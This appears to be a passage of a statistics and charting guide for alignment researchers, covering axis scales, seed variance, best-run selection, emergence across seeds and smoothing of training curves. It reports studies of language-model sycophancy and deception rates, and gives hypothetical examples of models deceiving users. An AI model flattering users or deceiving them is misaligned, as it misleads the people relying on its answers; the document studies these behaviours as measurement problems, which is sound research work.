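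Alignment researchers often have to decide how to plot a rate of zero and whether to plot successes or failures. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so a model that never deceived anyone is either missing from the plot or placed at an arbitrary floor that the researchers chose. Two monitors that catch 99% and 99.9% of attacks look almost level when their catch rates are plotted, whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. If the researchers plot the miss rates on a logarithmic axis instead, the monitors' 1% and 0.1% are as far apart as 10% and 1%.

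### How people misread charts

Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked the visual judgements people make when reading charts by accuracy, from position along a common scale (the most accurate) to shading and colour (the least). They tested part of the ranking in two experiments, each with 51 usable participants, who estimated what percentage one bar or pie slice was of another. Errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when people compared lengths as when they compared positions on a common scale, and about twice as large when they compared angles in a pie chart. Participants with technical jobs did no better than the others.

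Cleveland and McGill also showed that people misjudge the gap between two curves. People see the shortest distance between the curves instead of the vertical distance, so curves that rise steeply together seem to converge. In a scaling plot of two training methods, a constant advantage can therefore seem to shrink.

Even scientists often misread graphs with logarithmic axes. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses. On their overall measure, 93% of respondents read graphs correctly with linear axes and 56% with log-log axes. On one question the figures were 86% and 9%. These readers regularly saw logarithmic axes, which appeared in 22% of the papers in the journal *Ecology* in 2015.

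*The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (Romano, Sotis et al., 2020) is the best-known test of axis scales on the public. It showed about 2,000 US residents the same curve of COVID-19 deaths, half of them on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic one. In the linear group, 84% correctly identified which of two weeks had the larger increase in deaths, compared with 41% in the logarithmic group. Guessing would have done better than 41%, so many people must have taken the flattening line for a falling number of deaths. The logarithmic group also made worse forecasts for the following week, averaging 71,250 total deaths against 63,429 in the linear group, when the true number was 54,256. Both groups were about equally confident.

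Romano and colleagues also concluded that the scale changes people's policy preferences, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In the journal version, *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, the two groups hardly differ on closing businesses or wearing masks in the simplest comparison. Differences appear once the regressions control for other answers, including the comprehension questions, which the scale had affected. Controlling for answers that the treatment affected can create a difference in a randomised experiment. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment on 2,500 Canadians and found no effect on support for confinement. However, 54% of the participants already gave confinement the highest possible score, which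 left little room for an effect.

Other studies had found that logarithmic scales help people. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) offer a good explanation for the conflict, which is that the better scale depends on the task. They tested 95 students in Lithuania. On three questions about reading a graph of case numbers, 86%, 95% and 93% answered correctly with a linear scale, and 42%, 42% and 54% with a logarithmic one. A typical mistake was to read the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it is about 316. But when the students judged which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% were right with the logarithmic scale and 60% with the linear one. Computer science students did no better than language students at first, though they gained more from a two-slide lesson.

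None of these studies used AI papers. The ecologists are probably the closest match to alignment researchers, and their results give little reason to think that experts are immune to these effects.

### One trend on two scales

Two much-cited scaling plots seem to show different shapes of AI progress. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The leading models' index values rise in a fairly steady line when plotted against release date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead reports time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. On a linear axis, time horizons curve upwards exponentially.

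In 2026 Gregory Lewis argued that these are essentially one picture with a transformed vertical axis. Both methods assume that success follows an S-shaped curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Epoch AI models a score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. METR models the chance of completing a task that takes people a time t as

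P = σ(β(log h − log t))

where h is the time horizon and β sets the steepness. So log h plays the part in METR's formula that C plays in Epoch AI's. If both rise by a fixed amount each year, h is multiplied by a fixed factor each year, and the same progress is a straight line in C and an exponential in h. Algebra alone does not guarantee that C and log h rise together, because the two organisations use different tests, but in practice they correlate well.

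The choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis matters when people treat distances on the axis as amounts of capability. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. On a linear axis, the gap between them is 426 minutes, which is more than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, the gap is 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5.

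Lewis finds the first reading implausible as a description of capability. He suggests that the exponential may come from human working time, which grows exponentially as a task gets harder for the person doing it. For instance, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on the same tasks, though the tasks came from METR's own code. Few people would conclude that the engineers were ten times as capable.

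But Lewis does not think the index is the true scale either. Its units are a convention. When Epoch AI changed them, GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150, so it makes no sense to call one model twice as capable as another on this scale. The gaps between models also depend on the assumed S-curve. Another curve might fit the scores equally well and space the models differently.

The natural reply is that human time has a real zero and meaningful doublings. Two hours of work is twice as much as one, and employers pay for it by the hour. In answer to a similar argument, one of the people who built METR's test argued that large tasks break down into several smaller ones, and those into smaller ones again, so each step up in complexity multiplies the time. They also accepted that a model with twice the time horizon need not feel twice as good. Its user steps in half as often but has about twice as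 much code to understand each time, so the work might go only 1.2 times as fast.

That reply works for claims about time. The time horizon is measured in hours, so saying that it doubled requires no theory of capability, though whether the doublings will continue is a separate question. But if the time-horizon plot is the only evidence, the claim that AI capability is growing exponentially is still overstated, because an equally defensible axis shows linear growth. Concluding from the index that progress is only linear is an overstatement for the same reason.

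Both lines also get steeper in about 2024, even with time horizons on a logarithmic axis. Lewis suspects that the tests are partly responsible. In both measures, harder tests that separate models more sharply take over from easier ones at around the point where the line bends. In the index, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, but it is a reason not to count the two bends as independent signs of acceleration.

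### Accuracy against the logarithm of compute

A logarithmic horizontal axis can make increases in compute look smaller than they are. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. One chart plotted its accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong high-school students against the compute it used to answer, with compute on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line.

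In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord objected that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis hides an exponential rise in the compute required. If accuracy rises along such a line by 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, going from 20% to 80% takes 1,000 times as much compute, and each extra point requires increasing compute by about 12%. Ord contrasts this with Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, where a logarithmic vertical axis makes exponential progress look ordinary. The contrast is imperfect because chip production also grew exponentially, so a plot of chip progress against total production would need a logarithmic horizontal axis too.

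Ord also argues that a straight line on these axes is weak evidence of a clever method, because brute force can produce one too. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n. That chance is 20% after 22 attempts and 80% after 160, and between those points the curve is close to straight on a logarithmic axis. Ord cites published experiments that found similar lines on real benchmarks by running models up to thousands of times per problem. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but outsiders could not check because OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis.

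A chart for o1's successor, o3, did have numbers. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, versions of o1 had scored up to 32%, and o3 scored 76% with less compute and 88% with more. But the more expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person would do the same work for $3. Nobody had tested the two models at the same cost, so the chart didn't allow a like-for-like comparison. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. A few months later, Ord (2025) noted that the estimated cost of the cheaper o3 version had risen from $20 to $200 a puzzle, a tenfold correction that moves a point by one gridline on a logarithmic axis.

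Higher spending does not always mean poorer value, however. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* pointed out in 2026 that models also use more compute because they are doing larger tasks. If people charge $100 an hour, and a model does a one-hour task for $10 and a ten-hour task for $100, the model's cost rises tenfold but is still a tenth of what a person would charge. Redwood Research therefore recommends measuring cost as a fraction of human cost. This reply to Ord works where the tasks have grown, but not for ARC-AGI, where o3 cost 1,000 times as much as a person on the same puzzles. In an essay on the hourly cost of AI agents, Ord shows a similar comparison by adding lines of constant hourly cost to a log-log chart. Each line has a slope of 1, because at a fixed hourly rate, doubling the hours doubles the cost.

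### Truncated axes and a mislabelled bar

The range of an axis can mislead as much as its scale. If two models score 70 and 75, the second model's bar is 7% taller than the first's when the axis starts at zero, but twice as tall when the axis starts at 65.

Truncating the y-axis can make effects seem larger even when the chart's design signals the cut. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) found this in every type of chart it tested, though it argues that truncation can be helpful or harmful depending on what the chart is for. Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019) found that PhD students were susceptible too, including those in quantitative fields.

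The harm from truncating an axis depends on what readers are trying to judge. *To Cut or Not To Cut?* (Long and Kay, 2024) found, in experiments with grouped bar charts, that truncation did not stop people from comparing differences accurately, but it made them worse at judging percentage changes when it reversed the order of the visible ratios. Suppose retraining raises one model's harmlessness score from 80 to 90, a gain of 12.5%, and another's from 60 to 66, a gain of 10%. If the axis starts at 50, the first model's bar grows by a third and the second's by 60%, so the smaller improvement looks larger. With these scores, the order reverses once the axis starts above 30.

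Bars on a logarithmic axis are worse because the axis has no zero, so the bars' relative heights depend on where it starts. Bars for 10 and 100 have heights in the ratio 1 to 2 if the axis starts at 1, and 2 to 3 if it starts at 0.1. Science (2024) described an audit of 3,387 biology articles from 2023, of which 88% used bar graphs. About a third of those had mistakes, mostly cut axes or logarithmic ones, and the logarithmic axes caused the greater distortion. A commentator quoted in Nature (2024) saw no sign of an intent to deceive.

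A chart can also contain an error that no choice of scale or range explains. OpenAI's launch video for GPT-5 in August 2025 included a bar chart of deception rates in coding tasks. FlowingData, a website about data visualisation, noted that the bar labelled 50.0, for GPT-5, was shorter than the one labelled 47.4, for o3. Linear, logarithmic and truncated axes would all make the bar for the larger number taller. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's rate to 16.5%. The o3 bar was roughly three times as tall as GPT-5's, which fits 47.4 against 16.5, so GPT-5's bar was about the right height and the error was in its label.

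The false label was unintentional. It made OpenAI's new model look more deceptive than its old one, and anyone who copied the deception rate from it got a figure three times too high. Another chart in the video was wrong in GPT-5's favour, because it drew o3's coding score of 69.1% no higher than an older model's 30.8%.

### Rules for drawing the axes

Bars should start at zero on a linear axis. If that hides an important difference, researchers can use dots with confidence intervals instead, because readers judge dots by position, not length. Dots are also better on a logarithmic axis.

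The axis of a dot or line plot doesn't have to start at zero, but its range needs a reason. Correll and colleagues suggest choosing the range by the size of effect that would be meaningful. If a two-point change in a refusal rate would affect whether a company releases a model, an axis that spans ten points is reasonable, but one that spans half a point would make noise look like large changes. Panels that readers will compare need the same range, and the caption should mention any truncated axis.

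The axis title should name any transformation. Calling Bullshit's *Logarithmic scales* recommends labelling the marks with real values (10, 100, 1,000) rather than their logarithms (1, 2, 3), which a hurried reader will mistake for an ordinary scale. The caption can then state the slope, for example "each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points". When the horizontal axis shows compute or money, the ranges plotted for rival methods should overlap so that readers can compare the methods at the same compute or spending.

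When a conclusion depends on a curve's shape, researchers should show linear and logarithmic scales side by side. Romano and colleagues recommend this as a minimum when a chart for the public uses a logarithmic scale, although they did not test paired charts. The Lithuanian results support it indirectly, since each scale helped with the questions on which the other failed. If the claim is about the gap between two curves, researchers should plot the gap in its own panel, as Cleveland and McGill advised. They should also label it as a difference or a ratio, because two parallel rising lines on a logarithmic axis keep the same ratio while the difference between them grows.

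## Choosing the runs, seeds and models

Each point on a scaling plot would move if the researchers retrained the model, asked it the same questions again or wrote new ones. The whole trend might change if they tested another company's models, and no single error bar covers all these sources of variation.

### Four sources of chance

Language models usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they have computed, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise. It distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from testing on a limited sample of questions. If a model gets question i right with probability pᵢ, and p is the average over all the questions it might have faced, the two add up:

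p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side is the total variance of one answer to a randomly chosen question. The first term on the right is prediction noise, and the second is data noise.

Suppose two models both score about 50% on a test of 200 questions. The first always gets the same half right, so its score is identical every time the team repeats the test. The second has an even chance on every question, so its score varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. On a fresh set of 200 questions, both scores are uncertain by the same 3.5 points. If the team averages ten answers per question, the second model's uncertainty falls to 1.1 points. The first model's stays at 3.5 because it comes entirely from which questions are on the test. This is data noise, and only adding questions reduces it. Data noise is largest on small tests. *Practical Lessons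 from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a ranking from a 36-question test that changed when the test grew to 500 questions.

Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of this noise. Say model A gets 120 of 200 questions right and model B gets 130. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% interval for the 5-point gap is about −4 to 14 points. But suppose the models' results differ on only 14 questions, with B right on 12 and A right on 2. The paired 95% interval, which uses the question-by-question differences, is about 1.4 to 8.6 points.

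The paired interval still describes only two particular trained models. To claim that B's training method is better than A's, the team also has to know how much the score changes when it repeats the training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the study of reasoning in Greek, three runs of one configuration scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a fixed test of 1,000 questions. The models always gave their most probable answer, so neither prediction noise nor the questions could have caused the spread. The researchers judged it to be roughly twice the error papers usually report, which comes from the choice of questions. Other measurements varied little across the same three models. Their reasoning traces were 132, 148 and 152 words long, and almost all of them were in Greek. The spread of one quantity therefore can't be used to estimate the spread of another.

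| Source of chance | What a repeat would change | What an error bar must be based on |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of answers | New answers from the same model to the same questions | Repeated evaluations |
| Test questions | New questions of the same kind | The spread across questions |
| Training seed | A new model from the same data and method | Repeated training runs |
| Model family | Another developer's data and methods | Results from several families |

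The usual interval around a percentage, such as the 2.7% to 9.3% for the invented 16-billion-parameter model in the deception study, covers only the first two rows of the table. It leaves out variation between training runs, so it would be just as narrow even if retraining the model could double its rate of deception.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose a team trains n models with each of two methods, and that scores of models that differ only in seed have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true gain of δ reliably, the team needs δ to be z₁ + z₂ standard errors, which gives

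n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ²

Here z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm (1.96 for the usual 5%), and z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real gain (0.84 for 80%). If σ is 5 points, the team needs 16 runs of each method to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. With three runs of each, the smallest gain it could detect with the same reliability is about 11 points.

The σ in the formula has to be the standard deviation between training runs. A team that trains one model and evaluates it ten times can only estimate how many evaluations it needs, which is usually fewer than the number of training runs it needs.

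The standard deviation σ is also hard to estimate. The three Greek runs give an estimate of 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for the true value is 2.3 to 27.7. Using 4.4 in the formula gives the study's estimate of 11 seeds per condition for a 90% chance of detecting its largest effect. Using 2.3 gives 3 seeds, and using 27.7 gives about 400.

Sometimes a few runs are enough to make a small gain fairly convincing. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two sets of starting data for a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions about images, and trained three models from each. Models from one set averaged 69.58% with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, models from the other averaged 67.47% with a standard deviation of 1.08, and the first set was ahead in every run. The same 2-point gain would be lost in the Greek study's noise. The result still isn't conclusive, because a t-test that assumes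 equal spread in the two groups gives p ≈ 0.03, and one that doesn't gives p ≈ 0.07.

### The best of several runs

Choosing the best run inflates the result by a predictable amount. If runs differ only by chance and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three will beat the mean by 0.85 standard deviations on average, the best of five by 1.16 and the best of ten by 1.54. If the standard deviation is 5 points, a team that reports the best of ten runs will overstate its result by 7.7 points on average.

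Reporting the best of several runs matters most when only one side of a comparison gets the benefit. A team may run its own method k times while debugging the code, and run the older method once. If the two methods are equally good, each of the k + 1 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new method's best run wins with probability k/(k + 1). That is 83% for the best of five and 91% for the best of ten. A team can also get the same effect, without intending to, by dropping a run because it "failed to train" or picking the checkpoint with the highest test score. Checkpoints from one run resemble one another, though, so choosing among them inflates the score less than choosing among separate runs.

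Giving both methods the same number of tries removes the bias on average, but comparing their best scores is still noisy. It is cleaner to choose the winner and then rerun it with new seeds, because the new scores will fall back to the method's true mean.

Some researchers have searched for good seeds. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) noted that several well-known codebases included code for finding the best random seed.

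### Reruns in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers had to face these problems early because their results varied so much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used one algorithm to train a simulated robot to run, repeating the training ten times and changing only the seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and plotted the average learning curve for each group. The curves looked like the results of two different algorithms, and a t-test found a significant difference between them (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so this example shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often. Averages of five were standard at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used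 five seeds or fewer.

Henderson and colleagues also noted that some published results averaged only the top few of several trials. They found that the code affected results as much as the seed did. Three implementations of the same algorithm, with the same network, produced average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task.

Four years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) estimated how often small samples mislead. It examined five algorithms that had been tested on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which a program may practise each game for only two or three hours. Earlier papers had mostly used three to five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained each algorithm 100 times on every game, then drew small sets of those runs at random to see what a typical paper would have reported.

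The median score across games, the usual headline number, varied so much that it took 50 to 100 runs to estimate it reliably. When the researchers artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 25%, they needed 25 runs to show the improvement with medians, and for a 10% rise they needed 100. The published ranking of two of the algorithms was probably reversed. Another apparent winner, CURL, led because its developers used maximum scores where others used the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues measured an older rival in the same way as CURL, the rival's scores were far above those that CURL's developers had reported.

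Few teams can afford 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended a summary that is less noisy than the median, the interquartile mean. To compute it, researchers pool the scores from all runs on all tasks, discard the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest. Take eight scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human:

0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 9.2

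The mean is 1.5, almost entirely because of the last score. The median is 0.3 and depends only on the two middle values. The interquartile mean is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9)/4 = 0.4. If the top score rose to 20, the mean would nearly double and the interquartile mean would stay the same.

The error bar comes from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each task so that every resampled data set contains all the tasks. In the paper's tests, the intervals were reliable with about ten runs per task but too narrow with three.

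The interquartile mean is less suitable for many safety measurements. Suppose a team trains a model with ten seeds, and eight of the resulting models deceive users in 2% of tests while the other two do so in 60%. The interquartile mean is 2%, because it discards the two models that deceive most often. The ordinary mean is 13.6%, which is not close to the rate of any of the ten models. A performance profile, the other tool that Agarwal and colleagues proposed, is a better choice here. It plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score, so it would show that a fifth of the runs have a much higher deception rate than the rest.

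They also used a second benchmark, Procgen, to compute the chance that a newer algorithm would beat the older one it was said to improve on, for a randomly chosen task. This chance was only 50% to 70% for several of the claimed improvements, and 40% to 50% for one. These figures show less steady and decisive progress than a table of single numbers suggests. The claims could still be true, since a method can be slightly better on every task and still lose many individual comparisons.

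### Reruns of reasoning models

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found similar weaknesses in claims about training language models to reason. They tested nine open models on three sets of mathematics problems, 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed. One set was the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students. It has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points, and scores varied by up to 15 points from seed to seed.

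The paper describes spreads of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations. But the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent answers cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or about 9 points, and most of the standard deviations in the paper's AIME results are between 2 and 7. The larger figures are probably gaps between high and low runs. Still, a standard deviation of 5 points means that two evaluations of the same model will typically differ by more than one question. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on tests this small. Averaging ten would reduce a standard deviation of 5 points to about 1.6.

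They then retested published models under one protocol, with ten seeds for each AIME test. The first group of models in their results came from attempts to improve DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
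| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the retest, the gains on AIME 2024 were between 0.2 and 2.6 points, well within the noise. DeepScaleR's gain of about 8 points held up on both the 2024 and 2025 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues regard FastCuRL's gain as overfitting to older tests because it didn't carry over significantly to 2025. Their figures are slightly more favorable than that, since FastCuRL still leads by 4.7 points in 2025, a bit more than twice the standard error due to the evaluation seeds.

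Other claims held up well. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples, raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains in models not yet trained to reason.

The reported gains that vanished were overstated, but chance was only one of the causes. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved its score by up to 8 points. The retest also used a single trained model for each method, so its error bars reflect variation between repeated evaluations but not between training seeds. It is good evidence about which of the published models are better than their starting point, but it doesn't show whether Open-RS or DeepScaleR would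 come out ahead if their developers trained them again from scratch.

### When seeds split into two groups

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that scores cluster around a mean. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* shows that they can instead form two clusters, one from runs that learned a skill and one from runs that didn't. A plot with one run per model size can then show a jump even though the probability of learning the skill rises gradually with size.

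The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some models could do the longer sums and others failed almost completely, with few in between. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, they picked the seeds with the most sudden and the steadiest improvement. With the same data and settings, one curve would support a paper on emergence and the other one on smooth scaling. Picking two extremes out of 250 is itself strong selection, but the histograms of all the seeds show the same two groups.

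The following invented numbers show how this works. A run that learns the skill scores 80 and a run that doesn't scores 0.

| Model size | Runs that learn the skill | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 30% | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | 60% | 80 | 48 |
| 8 | 90% | 80 | 72 |

A team with one run at each size will most likely see scores of 0, 0, 80 and 80 and report a sudden new ability at size 4. About a quarter of such teams would see the score fall at some point as the models grew, and might report inverse scaling. A team that averages many seeds gets a smooth curve through 24 and 48, scores that no individual model gets. An accurate figure would show the share of runs that learn the skill separately from how well those runs do.

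This adds a third position to the dispute over whether jumps come from the choice of metric. The researchers rescored the addition models by the largest loss on any token, which contains no threshold, and the runs still fell into two groups. Each run's success or failure is therefore real, but the probability of success changes gradually. That probability does not always rise gradually from zero. One-layer models never learned to add longer numbers however wide they were, and the two groups appeared abruptly once a model had enough layers. Typical runs improved only at larger sizes, so using the jump in a single-run plot to estimate the size a model needs would have given too high a figure.

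Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last layers to random values using 80 different seeds, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored at least 25%. The larger model scored at least 25% with every seed at the 10% mix.

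This evidence is weaker than that from the addition task. A score near zero on a four-option test means that the model failed to answer in the right format, so the split is mainly between models that learned the format and models that didn't. Resetting a few layers also isn't the same as training from scratch. It isn't known whether frontier models split this way on skills such as deception, because nobody outside the developers could afford the runs. The Greek study is at least suggestive, because one of the three runs came out low and the researchers thought the pattern looked more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. That run scored 36% on logic questions, against 56% and 54% for the other two, though the researchers attributed such swings to some runs answering "unknown" where others answer "true", not to a loss of ability.

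### Sycophancy in different model families

The best-known disagreement about model size in alignment research concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's opinion or mistaken belief. The two sides tested different families of models, so more seeds would not have settled the disagreement.

In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, on questions without a correct answer. In one set, a user introduces themselves as a researcher in natural language processing, gives an opinion on the state of the field, and asks whether the model agrees with a related claim. The team plotted the share of answers that matched the user's opinion, which rose steeply with model size. The amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made little difference, and the steep rise appeared even in base models, which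 have only learned to predict text. This was surprising because many people had blamed sycophancy on RLHF, which rewards answers that people like.

A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, found this odd, because a base model has little reason to be confident that the speaker who answers will share the user's view. nostalgebraist ran the test about language research on OpenAI's models, first quickly and then again in 2023 with shared code. The base models agreed with the user about half the time, as they would by chance. In the first run, the smaller curie model agreed 48% of the time, the larger davinci 49%, and a later base model, code-davinci-002, 57%. In the second run, davinci agreed 53.7% of the time and its successor davinci-002 53.5%. An OpenAI employee reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. The test could detect sycophancy, since two OpenAI models with further training, text-davinci-002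 and text-davinci-003, agreed with the user 95% and 93% of the time.

One of the Anthropic researchers suggested that the two sides had computed different statistics. Nostalgebraist had averaged the probability that a model gave to the agreeing answer, whereas the Anthropic team had counted how often that answer was the more probable of the two. A model that gave the agreeing answer a probability of 0.55 on every question would score 55% by the first method and 100% by the second. Nostalgebraist also computed the second statistic and got very similar results.

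A reader then noticed that nostalgebraist's prompts left out the words "I believe the best answer is", which Anthropic had put at the end as part of the model's reply. Adding them raised davinci's rate from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's from 53.5% to 52.6%. Neither change comes close to explaining a steep rise. A third suspicion was that Anthropic's "no RLHF" models had already learned to imitate a polite and helpful assistant by another method. Perez replied that the paper had not used that method.

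Google's models gave similar results to Anthropic's. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave the same three sets of questions to PaLM base models and found that sycophancy rose by 19.8% between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% between 62 and 540 billion. They had no firm explanation, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. That might be part of the reason, but it doesn't fit GPT-4's base model, which could surely work this out and still agreed with the user only slightly more often than chance.

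Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five open lineages, from base model to release. They separated two behaviours that researchers had both called sycophancy. When a prompt contained someone's claim about the answer, every base model leaned towards it, and leaned further if the claim came from a professor than if it came from a stranger described as usually wrong. When a user objected after the model had answered, base models mostly kept their answer, and every version with further training gave it up more often than its base model did. So researchers who trace sycophancy to pre-training and those who trace it to later training can both be right about what they measured.

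Yao and colleagues also show why a rate of changed answers can mislead. They define the gap as how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one in log-probability, and the push as how much the suggestion narrows it. The answer changes only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Later training widened the gaps by a factor of about 2 to 20, so the trained models often changed their answers less than their base models did, even though the suggestions pushed them no less. Two model families with equal pushes but different gaps would therefore produce different lines on a scaling plot.

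None of this explains why Perez and colleagues and nostalgebraist got conflicting results. Both used the same kind of single prompt, so the distinction between prompts and conversations can't account for the conflict. Opinion questions also have no correct answer for a model to stick to. The remaining possible explanations are the text the models learned from and the details of their pre-training, which differ between companies. Nobody has run the experiment that would separate these two explanations, which is to train base models of several sizes on two collections of text and give them all the same test.

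Other tests show the opposite trend. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models held their position longer when users kept disagreeing. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that sycophancy fell as Qwen 3 models grew from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. It also found that raw scores overstated sycophancy, especially for models below 8 billion parameters, because these models often changed their answers erratically.

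| Models | Kind of test | Sycophancy as size increases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, including base models | Opinion stated in the prompt | Rises steeply |
| OpenAI base models | The same, on language research only | Stays near 50% |
| Google PaLM base models | Opinion stated in the prompt | Rises |
| Models from several developers | Repeated disagreement in conversation | Falls |
| Qwen 3 | Medical questions | Falls |

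The Anthropic plot is a sound description of Anthropic's models, and the PaLM results make it unlikely that the trend was a fluke of one company's code. But the claim that sycophancy grows with size in language models generally is overstated, because a researcher could just as reasonably have tested OpenAI's base models and plotted a flat line.

Adding more sizes from one family would not have revealed this. Testing four sizes narrows the error bar on that family's slope, but the four models share most of their data and methods, so they count as roughly one observation for a claim about language models in general. If each family's line were equally likely to slope up or down, three families would all slope up by chance one time in eight. A scaling plot used to support a general claim therefore needs a separate line for each family, and the text should state how many families the claim is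 based on.

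## Smoothing and averaging curves

Repeated runs produce jagged, overlapping lines, so researchers usually smooth each line, average the lines, or do both before they publish a figure. Either step can shift the point at which a behaviour seems to appear, or make a sudden jump look gradual. The risk is greatest in plots of behaviour over training, where researchers often draw their conclusions from the shape of the line.

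### The moving average in a training dashboard

Developers follow training on dashboards, which usually offer to smooth each line with an exponential moving average:

s_t = α·s_{t−1} + (1 − α)·x_t

Here x_t is the new measurement, s_t is the smoothed value, and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.99, each smoothed value is 99% the previous smoothed value and 1% new data. A measurement from k steps ago has weight (1 − α)·α^k, so the average age of the data is α/(1 − α), or 99 steps. If the noise at each step is independent, smoothing reduces its variance to (1 − α)/(1 + α) of the original, about 0.5%. Movellan's *A Quickie on Exponential Smoothing* shows that a plain average of 199 points gives the same reduction.

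Suppose a model's rate of deceptive answers jumps from 0% to 40% at step 500. The smoothed line takes 69 steps to reach 20% and about 230 to reach 36%, so readers would probably date the change to around step 570 and call it gradual. Smoothing also nearly hides short spikes. If every answer is deceptive for five steps and no answers are deceptive before or after, the smoothed line peaks at 4.9%.

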